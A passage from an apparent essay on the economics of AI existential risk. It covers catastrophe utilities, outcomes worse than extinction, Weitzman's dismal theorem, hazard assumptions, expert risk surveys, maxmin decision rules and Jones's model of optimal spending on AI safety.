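If there are several kinds of catastrophe, u_C is an average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

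u_C(a) = [π₁(a) · u₁ + π₂(a) · u₂ + …] / [π₁(a) + π₂(a) + …]

The average changes whenever the action makes one kind of catastrophe more or less likely relative to the others. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, permanent loss of control has a utility of 50, and success still has a utility of 130. The table compares four ways of building the same AI.

| Policy | Extinction | Loss of control | Any catastrophe | u_C | Expected utility |
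|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10% | 10% | 20% | 25 | 109 |
| Halve the risk of losing control | 10% | 5% | 15% | 16.7 | 113 |
| Halve the risk of extinction | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33.3 | 115.5 |
| Trade extinction risk for loss of control | 2% | 20% | 22% | 45.5 | 111.4 |

The second and third policies have the same total probability of catastrophe but different expected utilities. The fourth has the highest probability of catastrophe but is still better than having no safeguards, so a single forecast of the chance of "catastrophe" isn't enough to rank these policies. In the marginal condition, the shift in the average appears in the first term, π · u_C′.

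A catastrophe that concentrates wealth can have much higher utility than death. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, which gives 6 for an average American life today. Suppose that AI raises average consumption tenfold, but 99% of people end up with half of today's average and the other 1% get everything else. Average utility is then about 5, compared with 6.9 if everyone received the new average. A planner choosing between today's world and a gamble between the equal and unequal outcomes should accept up to a 48% chance of the unequal one. If the bad outcome were extinction instead, she should accept at most a 13% chance of it.

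This calculation leaves out most of what worries Lashkari. Utility in Jones's models depends only on consumption, so a rich person with nothing worthwhile to do counts as better off than a worker today, and a dictator's subject counts as well off as a free citizen with the same consumption. To include power or purpose, a modeler would have to add them to the utility function and decide how much consumption they are worth. Unemployment that lasted only ten or twenty years would be a drawback of success rather than a catastrophe, and would belong in u_N.

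The value of a permanent loss of control depends heavily on whose welfare counts. If the AI systems in charge kept everyone healthy and rich, people alive today might live better than they do now. On an impersonal view, losing control could still be almost as bad as extinction, because those systems would also decide what happened over the following billion years.

### Futures worth almost nothing

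A planner who takes the impersonal view has to decide how little a future must be worth to count as a catastrophe. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), the Forethought supplement that derives the S × F model, counts any future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a catastrophe, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%.

They need this margin because they think an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. For instance, it might produce conscious machines with good or bad lives. If only a value of exactly zero counted as failing to survive, nearly all current longtermist work, including preventing a takeover, would arguably count as improving the futures in which humanity survives.

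Rounding these futures to zero usually causes little error. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8%, and counting the value of a catastrophe at the edge of the margin (0.1%) would add only 0.02 percentage points. The error is larger if futures with survival are also poor. If F is 1%, such a catastrophe is worth a tenth as much as survival, so preventing it does 10% less good than the model implies.

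The margin might be large in absolute terms, because it is a small fraction of a value that might be enormous. The 10^16 people who could live on Earth over the next billion years are at most a ten-millionth of the number who could live around the stars of our supercluster. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, a future in which humanity flourishes for a billion years but never leaves Earth is well within the margin and counts as an existential catastrophe, though few people would call it one. Someone who combines a survey's probability of "existential catastrophe" with the S × F model should check that the respondents meant the same thing by the term.

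Human extinction may not be worth zero, because another species or aliens might take humanity's place. MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. They also think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

To see how aliens affect the comparison, suppose that they would use half of the resources within humanity's reach if humanity weren't there. If the two civilizations met, they would divide that half equally. Each gets 10% of the best possible value from whatever it uses. Then there are three totals to compare:

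- If humanity survives, all the resources are in use, and the total is 10%.
- If humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind, the aliens use half, and the total is 5%.
- If an AI takes over and fills its three quarters with worthless structures, the aliens use the remaining quarter, and the total is 2.5%.

The takeover is worse than if life on Earth had ended, because the AI keeps the aliens from resources they would have used well. If value is measured by the difference that life from Earth makes, the takeover's value is negative and far outside the margin around zero, so it would count as survival under MacAskill and Trammell's own definition. They avoid this absurd result by moving the zero to a universe in which AIs without feelings spread and pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. On this scale, extinction without a takeover is worth 2.5 and survival is worth 7.5. A pandemic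 that killed everyone would then destroy only two thirds as much value as a takeover that did.

Allowing for aliens also lowers F. Forethought gives F as (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2), where f is the expected value of humanity's future before allowing for aliens, f* is the value of the best feasible future, and A is the share of the resources that aliens would otherwise use. If A is one half, F falls from 10% to 7.7%. The formula seems to subtract what the aliens lose to humanity but not what humanity loses to the aliens. If A is 1, the aliens would use everything equally well without us, so our survival should make no difference, yet the formula still gives it half its original value. Subtracting both losses lowers F to 6.9% when A is one half. This correction strengthens MacAskill and Trammell's claim that aliens lower F.

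On a person-affecting view, the pandemic and the takeover are equally bad, because both kill everyone alive and who uses the stars afterwards makes no difference to the people killed.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures might be worse than no future. A regime that tortured its subjects could last for millions of years, or AI systems might create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. In the example with 100 and 130, the cutoff is 30 / (130 − u_C). It falls to 2.7% when u_C is −1,000 and to 0.3% when it is −10,000, and it approaches zero as u_C falls without limit.

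Such outcomes can determine the decision even if they are rare. Suppose that one catastrophe in 1,000 is worth −1 million and the rest are worth zero. The average is −1,000, so the cutoff is 2.7%, compared with 23% if every catastrophe is worth zero. At the 2.7% cutoff, the terrible outcome has a probability of less than 3 in 100,000 but accounts for nearly all of the reduction in expected utility.

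The cutoff falls to zero only if holding back is safe. If the worst outcome has probability b without the AI, and a successful AI would remove that risk, the cutoff falls towards b instead. The planner then ignores every other benefit and chooses whichever option makes the worst outcome less likely. This resembles Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which aims to avoid a different outcome. A planner who gave the worst outcome a utility of minus infinity would violate the continuity condition of expected utility theory.

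With γ = 2, Jones's utility function can give very poor lives a utility far below that of death. A person living on 1% of today's average American consumption, or $400 a year, has a utility of 7 − 100, or −93. That is about 15 times as far below death as an average American life is above it, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This doesn't affect Jones's results, because his catastrophe kills everyone, but it is very important in a model of disasters that leave survivors destitute.

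### The dismal theorem

Economists have already debated unlimited losses from climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used 22 scientific studies to estimate a 5% chance that eventual warming exceeds 10°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 20°C, though he called these estimates extremely crude. He then asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption, with certainty, about two centuries from now.

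If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, an extra unit of future consumption is worth the average of C^(−γ), reduced by a factor for time preference. The extra unit is worth most in futures where people are very poor, so its average value depends heavily on how likely those futures are.

If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the probability of a very deep loss falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises, so the average is finite. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails, so extreme losses are much more likely.

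In those tails, the probability falls only as a power of the loss, while the value of the extra unit rises exponentially. Suppose the loss is measured in logarithms, the probability density falls with its tenth power, and γ is 2. Doubling the loss from 10 to 20 makes it about 1,000 times less likely but makes the extra unit nearly 500 million times as valuable. The average value of the extra unit is therefore infinite, and people today should give up almost everything for one more unit in the future.

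Weitzman avoids an infinite result by adding a level of consumption below which people die, and he sets the utility of death to zero. He derives this level from a parameter λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life but represents "something more like the value of statistical civilization as we know it". His dismal theorem states that, however much evidence people have, the amount of present consumption they should give up for one extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ increases.

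In the two-state formula, λ is the distance U0 − u_C, measured in units of today's consumption. With γ = 2 and λ = 100, roughly the value for an individual life, people die when consumption falls to about 1% of today's level. An extra unit of consumption at that threshold is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If λ is 1,000, the threshold is lower, and an extra unit there is worth about a million times as much as one today. A 0.1% chance of falling to the threshold therefore adds about 10 to the price in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The bound makes the price finite, but the price then depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

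The theorem assumes that people remain averse to risk however poor they become, that the possible damage extends to everything they value, and that their prior beliefs give enough probability to very large spreads in outcomes. The infinite price is for a unit of consumption that is certain to reach even the poorest future, which few real policies could deliver. Making an AI catastrophe less likely is a different kind of benefit, so that price doesn't directly apply to spending on AI safety.

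In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the Yale economist William Nordhaus agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distribution, but concludes that the conditions the theorem requires are limited and don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) traces the infinite expected loss to combining fat tails with unlimited exposure. If the tails are thin or the possible damage is limited, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

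Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technical details. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from special assumptions, and Weitzman seems right that removing it with an arbitrary bound doesn't resolve the underlying difficulty.

Jones's models avoid the problem because their catastrophe has a single fixed utility, but it returns if worse outcomes are possible. The possible catastrophes might, for example, have utilities of −100, −1,000, −10,000 and so on. If each is 20 times less likely than the one before, it contributes half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only 5 times less likely, it contributes twice as much, and the total is infinite. We have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how quickly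 the probabilities fall.

Unlimited good outcomes can make Jones's planner accept any risk short of certain extinction, whereas a planner who faces an unlimited loss refuses to add any risk. If unlimited gains and losses are both possible, expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the formula can't rank the options.

CRRA utility can't limit both gains and losses. It has a ceiling but no floor when γ is above 1, a floor but no ceiling when γ is below 1, and neither when γ is exactly 1. Jones and Weitzman both use a γ of 2, which limits the gains in Jones's model but not the losses in Weitzman's. A modeler who wants both limits has to add a floor. Suppose today's life has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7, and a gamble leads to either unlimited wealth or the worst outcome. With a floor at 0, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of the worst outcome is below about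 14%. With a floor at −93, the utility of living on $400 a year, that cutoff falls to 1%.

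## How the probability of catastrophe enters

Jones makes up two hazards for his growth model. His second model, as he points out, avoids the need to choose one because it yields a risk cutoff, which is useful only to readers who have their own estimate of the risk to compare it with. With either model, someone has to decide how the danger depends on what people do with the AI, and then find numbers for it.

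### A constant hazard or a single draw

With a constant hazard δ, the chance of surviving T periods of AI use is e^(−δT), so each additional period lowers it by the same fraction. Consumption also grows by a constant percentage per period. At a hazard of 1% and growth of 10%, each doubling of consumption lowers the chance of survival by about 7% of its previous value. Going from $40,000 a year to $80,000 is as dangerous as going from $1 million to $2 million, although the second step would presumably take far more powerful systems. A constant hazard is a reasonable model of accidents and misuse, where every year brings new opportunities for the same sort of disaster, but a worse model of a danger that rises with capability.

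If a single random draw determines whether catastrophe occurs, light use of AI is as dangerous as heavy use, and anyone who survives the first day can keep using it indefinitely without further risk. This assumption fits the fear that a superintelligent system either has acceptable goals when its developers switch it on or doesn't.

A modeler can also combine a one-time risk d with a later hazard h, so that the chance of survival is (1 − d) · e^(−hT). The one-time risk doesn't affect how long Jones's planner runs the AI, because it reduces the expected utility of every T by the same proportion, but it can stop her from starting. At a hazard of 1%, a planner with log utility would start if d were below about 10%. With γ = 2, she would start only if d were below 1.4%, because the few years of growth she wants are worth little to her.

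How long it is worth using AI also depends on when the danger comes. Take three planners with log utility who all think that 40 years of AI use carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the hazard is 1% a year throughout, the planner stops after 40 years. If it rises steadily from zero to 2% as the systems become more capable, she stops after 24 years and accepts a 13% risk of extinction. If it falls steadily from 2% to zero as people get better at running the systems, using AI for less than about 24 years is worse than never using it, but using it for 40 years is better. By then the hazard is gone, so she has no reason to stop. We have no record of past superintelligent systems from which to judge which planner is right.

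### Probabilities for each action

A planner needs π(a), the probability of catastrophe for each action a she might take. Most surveys ask only how likely a catastrophe is, so each respondent has to guess what governments and companies will do and average over the guesses. A respondent who puts the risk at 2% with strict controls and 18% without them, and thinks controls are as likely as not, will answer 10%. A planner deciding whether to impose the controls needs the 2% and the 18% rather than their average.

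Even someone who considers AI extremely dangerous, and therefore expects governments to stop it, can give a low probability of catastrophe. A reader of the commentator Hanania made this point in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and added that it would be a mistake to use such forecasts to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

The newest large survey of researchers has this defect. The research group AI Impacts, which has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, ran it in December 2024 and published the results only in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, 1,489 people answered the extinction question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of those contacted took part. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, with some answers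 as high as 100%.

In its standard question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question specifies neither a date nor a policy, and it covers losses of control that people might survive, so the answers don't fit Jones's definition of catastrophe. The previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median answer to this question was 5%. The increase since then might reflect researchers changing their minds or a difference in who replied.

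Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. As constant hazards, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Williams's is 40% a year. Irving's can't be converted because he gave no period.

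The period over which a risk is spread can alone determine whether Jones's planner uses the AI. A 20% risk spread over ten years of AI use is a hazard of 2.2% a year, and she refuses the AI. Spread over twenty years, the same risk is a hazard of 1.1% a year, and she uses it.

### Forecasts under different conditions

Two recent studies asked experts for probabilities under more than one condition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to asking about actions. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks under business as usual, but for only five with pragmatic mitigations. Those five include cyberattacks and the centralization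 of power.

So these experts think policy makes a considerable difference. But counting the risks that cross a 10% threshold doesn't show how far each probability falls, and the minimum for the outcomes they considered was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 that uses a much higher threshold, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's forecasts depend on how fast AI improves by 2030.

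| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a planner could choose between these two worlds, and treated the catastrophe as extinction, she should choose rapid progress only if it made the surviving world at least 9% better, since 0.98/0.90 is about 1.09. With γ = 2, higher consumption alone wouldn't be enough for Jones's planner. Growth of 10% makes the future 5% better than ordinary growth does, and unlimited wealth makes it just under 8% better. If AI also halved mortality, the gain would be well above 9%.

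The pace of progress isn't a choice, though. Progress might be slow because the research turns out to be hard or because cautious governments hold it back, and the forecast for the slow world mixes these cases. A planner therefore can't use it to predict what would happen if she slowed down a technology that would otherwise have advanced quickly. The slow world also has capable AI assistants, so its 2% isn't an estimate of the risk of building nothing.

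The same panel provides some evidence on background risk. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI. In the slow world, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is near 7%, which again leaves about five points for other causes. These estimates are rough because they come from subtracting and dividing medians. Still, the experts don't seem to expect advanced AI to remove humanity's other dangers, and background risk raises the cutoff only if AI is expected to do so.

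In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work.

### Criticisms of the surveys

Lashkari lists four psychological biases that could distort AI Impacts' results: probability compression, the availability heuristic, overconfidence and framing. Compression is the tendency to report small probabilities as larger than one believes them to be, and large ones as smaller. This matters because the difference between 0.5% and 5% can reverse a planner's decision. The availability heuristic leads people to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine it, and films about killer robots make an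 AI catastrophe easy to imagine.

He also quotes two critics of the survey's purpose. The author Weiss-Blatt accuses its organizers of "running a well-funded panic campaign" and wants the media to mention their links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports a complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

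Wording does affect the answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That is a noticeable difference but not one that makes the worry disappear. (All the versions mentioned extinction, so they can't show what people would have said without the prompt.)

Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She assigns questions at random, so people who worry about extinction can't choose to answer the question about it, and participants answer 96% of their questions on average. This is a good reply to the charge that worried people are more likely to answer the extinction question, but they may still be more likely to take the survey. For example, if the tenth of researchers who replied have an average estimate of 18%, and the other nine tenths would have averaged 2%, the average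 for all researchers would be 3.6%.

Dietterich's other complaint bears more directly on the static models. He thinks the survey concentrates on how much people should worry, when researchers should be analyzing the risks carefully and setting policy to reduce them. That analysis would have to estimate the risk under each policy, so it might give a planner the right probability of catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt's charge, even if true, wouldn't establish that probability.

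More polling of the usual kind won't help much in estimating the probability of catastrophe. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. An expected-utility model needs a numerical probability, which "very plausible" doesn't provide. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question, but warns that these answers probably echo published polls of experts.

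### When only the average matters

In a yes-or-no choice, a planner who doesn't know the probability of catastrophe, π, may need only its average. This holds even if she is also unsure of U1, the utility of successful AI, as long as she considers the two independent, meaning that learning one would not change her beliefs about the other. If catastrophe has a utility of zero, the expected utility of going ahead is the average of (1 − π) · U1, which under independence equals the average of (1 − π) times the average of U1. A planner who is sure that the risk is 10% should therefore make the same choice as one who thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

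This makes the mean of a survey more relevant than its median. Someone who gave equal credence to each of AI Impacts' respondents would put the risk at their mean, 18%. If her cutoff were 15%, she would hold back, though she would have gone ahead if she had used the median of 10%.

The rule fails when she also chooses how long to use the AI. Let the hazard be either zero or 2% a year, with equal probability. Her chance of surviving 40 years is the average of 100% and 45%, which is 72%, compared with 67% if the hazard were certain to be 1%. The gap widens with time, because the chance of survival never drops below one half. A planner with log utility would stop after 40 years at a certain 1%, but here she never stops. Her consumption grows without limit in the safe world, and that outweighs the near-certainty of extinction in the other. With γ = 2, the same uncertainty only lengthens her use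 of the AI from 4.5 years to 5. (She fixes the length in advance in both cases, so she can't learn which hazard is the true one.)

### When large gains and large risks come together

Independence is also a doubtful assumption about AI. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, building the AI carries no risk and success is worth 110. In the other, the risk is 20% and success is worth 190. The average risk is 10% and the average value of success is 150, so multiplying the averages gives 0.9 × 150 = 135. The correct calculation works out each world separately and then averages:

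0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 190 = 55 + 76 = 131.

If the status quo is worth 133, the planner should not build, but she would build if she multiplied the averages. Multiplying them overstates expected utility by 4, the covariance between the risk and the value of success, because catastrophe strikes only in the world where success is worth most. The two-state formula still works if u_N is the average value of success given survival, which is about 145.6 rather than 150 because catastrophe sometimes prevents the outcome worth 190.

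Jones believes that the state of the world in which AI greatly raises living standards is also the one most likely to pose existential risk. Each of his cutoffs assumes a known amount of growth, so the cutoffs don't include this correlation and are easy to misuse with a survey.

With γ = 2, for example, his planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. Suppose AI is equally likely to be too weak to matter, with no extra growth and no danger, or to bring 10% growth and a 6% risk of extinction. The planner should reject it, even though the overall risk is only 3%. She neither gains nor loses by adopting weak AI, so only the powerful case should affect her decision, and there the risk exceeds 4.9%. A survey's overall probability of catastrophe includes futures in which AI has little effect, so someone who compares it with a cutoff calculated for rapid growth will accept too much risk.

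One of Hanania's readers similarly argues that much of the probability of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and that an AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more capable of killing everyone. The fivefold difference between the expert panel's slow and rapid worlds supports this argument.

The correlation could be negative for some causes of risk. A careless developer, for example, might produce systems that are both dangerous and not very useful. If the risk were 20% in the world where success is worth 110 and zero in the world where it is worth 190, the expected utility of building would be 139, which is higher than the value calculated from the averages.

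### Planning for the worst plausible probability

All of this assumes the planner can settle on probabilities, if only by averaging other people's. Lashkari asks whether the planner should instead be averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The classic illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer bets with known odds, so they would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls can justify both preferences.

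The rule Lashkari writes down is called maxmin. The planner starts with a set Π of probabilities she considers plausible, works out the expected utility of each action under the least favorable member of the set, and picks the action for which this worst case is best:

max over a of [ min over π in Π of π(a) · u_C(a) + (1 − π(a)) · u_N(a) ].

In the earlier example, the status quo is worth 100, successful AI 130 and catastrophe 0. Suppose the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere between 1% and 30%. Building is then worth 128.7 at 1% and 91 at 30%. A maxmin planner would not build, because 91 is less than 100. A planner who used the midpoint, 15.5%, would value building at about 110 and go ahead.

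The case for the rule is that no one can justify using 15.5%, which is just the midpoint between two guesses, and experts' guesses can differ enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. A planner responsible for everyone's lives might reasonably want a decision she can defend whichever group turns out to be right. The rule also makes it harder for someone who wants to build AI to pick a convenient estimate.

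However, the rule uses only the worst member of the set. In this yes-or-no choice, that is always the highest probability, so the planner just compares the top of her range with the 23% cutoff.

| Set of probabilities | Worst case for building | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% to 20% (the institute's two groups) | 104 | Build |
| 1% to 25% (middle half of AI Impacts' respondents) | 97.5 | Hold back |
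| 1% to 30% | 91 | Hold back |
| Up to 100% (all of AI Impacts' respondents) | 0 | Hold back |

The rule doesn't specify how extreme an estimate the decision-maker should take seriously. If she takes every respondent seriously, she won't build however large the benefit, even if new evidence convinces nearly all of them that AI is safe. A milder rule also gives some weight to the best case. If the estimates range from 1% to 30%, she would build unless the worst case got more than about 76% of the weight.

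A planner who is cautious about probabilities doesn't have to ban the AI if she can choose how intensively to use it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of partial use, that benefits grow in proportion to use and risk grows with the square of use, but that the risk at full use could be anything from 1% to 30%. The maxmin planner would choose about 42% of full use, where the worst-case risk is 5%. A planner who used the midpoint of that range would choose about 73%.

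A more serious objection is that the risk of not building is ambiguous too. The example treats the status quo as a sure 100, but nobody knows the probability that a war or an engineered pandemic will end humanity if AI doesn't. Suppose this background risk is between zero and 20%, and a successful AI would remove it. The worst case for holding back is then 80, which is lower than the worst case of 91 for building, so a planner using the same rule now builds the AI. This happens whenever the upper end of the range is above 9%, and Binder's illustrative 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century. If the AI would leave the background risk unchanged, both worst cases shrink in the same proportion and the planner still holds back. The expert panel's forecasts fit this assumption better, because they put the risk from other causes at about five percentage points whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

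## Spending on safety, and the choices of competing developers

A planner who finds an AI too dangerous can use less of it or pay to make it safer. In his later model, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much income people should give up to reduce the risk.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of spending that guard against a loss. Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, makes the loss less likely, which lowers π in the two-state formula. Self-insurance, such as a sprinkler system, makes the loss smaller if it happens, which raises u_C.

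Most spending on AI safety is self-protection, because it aims to prevent the catastrophe. Shelters and food stockpiles are self-insurance, and their value depends on whose lives count. A shelter that saved 10,000 people while everyone else died would prevent about one death in a million. But if the survivors could rebuild, it would save most of the value of the long-run future. A planner who takes the person-affecting view should spend almost nothing on the shelter, while one who takes the impersonal view might spend a great deal.

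Ehrlich and Becker also pointed out that cautious people don't necessarily buy more self-protection. Self-insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, which suits anyone who dislikes risk. Self-protection costs the same in both outcomes, so it makes the worst one slightly worse. Someone who buys an alarm and is still burgled loses the price of the alarm as well as the stolen goods.

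### Jones's safety model

People spend x of their income y on safety and consume the rest. At the end of the period, humanity either goes extinct, with probability δ(x), or goes on to a future worth V, which people discount by a factor β. They choose x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V.

Lashkari therefore writes the catastrophe utility as u(y − x). It isn't zero, as it is in the growth model, because people still live and consume during the period before the catastrophe. The survival utility is u(y − x) + βV. At the best choice, the utility of the last dollar spent equals the reduction in risk it buys, multiplied by the value of later life:

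u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ0 + φ · δ0 · e^(−kx).

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ0 is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. The baseline also assumes that the danger comes after ten years, γ is 2, people discount the future by 1% a year, and future generations have no weight. A $10 million value of life is about 180 times annual consumption per person, which was $56,000 in 2023. Jones lowers this to about 120 years of consumption because the average person will have fewer years left in ten years' time and because the value is discounted.

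With these numbers, the optimal spending on safety in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. The table shows how Jones's result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Extinction risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1% → 0.67% |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | 0.5% → 0.39% |
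| Twice the risk | 23.2% | 2% → 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 1% → 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 1% → 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 1% → 0.56% |

These results depend mainly on the risk and the value of life. Halving the value of life to $5 million has the same effect on spending as halving the risk. Curvature largely determines the results of the growth model but matters little here, because people are giving up part of their present income rather than gambling for enormous wealth. With the value of life held fixed, Jones's equation gives spending of about 18% when γ is 1 and 14% when γ is 3. Spending falls slightly because, with higher curvature, each further cut in consumption lowers utility more.

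Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Let ξ be the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T the number of years until the danger comes, and WTP the most people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. They should spend nothing if

ξ · T · WTP < 1.

In the baseline, WTP is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would be zero.

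Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The initial risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the best level is zero in only 13% of the simulations.

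### The comparison with Covid

Jones introduces these large numbers by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk, so similar spending might be justified. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

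Lashkari doubts that Covid and AI risk are alike. Covid was clearly killing people, and the cost of fighting it was well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. He suggests comparing AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, though climate trends are easier to predict.

Taken at face value, the Covid comparison also supports much less spending than the model. If 4% of a year's GDP was reasonable for a risk of 0.3%, a risk of 1% would justify about 13% of a year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% a year, a twelfth of Jones's baseline result.

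The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with Jones's starting value of life. On his figures, removing all of the avoidable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.6 years of GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. This reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so people would be paying about four times what the added safety is worth to them.

The calculation appears to count the benefits of ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. In the test for zero spending, for example, a longer T makes spending more effective but no more expensive. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the spending figures in Jones's table apply to risks ten times as large. A 10% risk then justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%, but a risk below about 2.4% justifies no spending. Optimal spending would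 also be zero in most of the baseline simulations, in which the risk never exceeds 2%.

The figures come from a draft of March 2025, and Jones repeated them in his slides that July. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. The chapter's simpler calculation doesn't have the same problem. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million, and spreading that over two decades gives about 5% of GDP a year. But this is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and the calculation doesn't estimate how much risk the spending would remove.

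The case for spending on safety can remain strong after the correction. Surveyed researchers often estimate the risk at well above 2.4%. In the last row of the table, Jones counts one future generation, which justifies spending about 2.6% of GDP a year even at a risk of 1%.

Safety may also be much cheaper than Jones assumes. If spending 1% of a year's GDP could remove half of the avoidable risk, the best policy for a 1% risk would be to spend about 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, which would remove nearly all of the avoidable risk. Jones's simulations don't include this possibility, because even where spending is most effective, removing 99% of the avoidable risk takes a full year's GDP.

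Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk, and Jones lists this among his open questions. Lashkari shows that the amount worth spending depends heavily on it. If spending 1% more lowered the risk by only 0.01% of its size, a 1% risk would justify spending about $1,000 per person, compared with nearly $14,000 in Jones's baseline.

### Tolerated risks near zero

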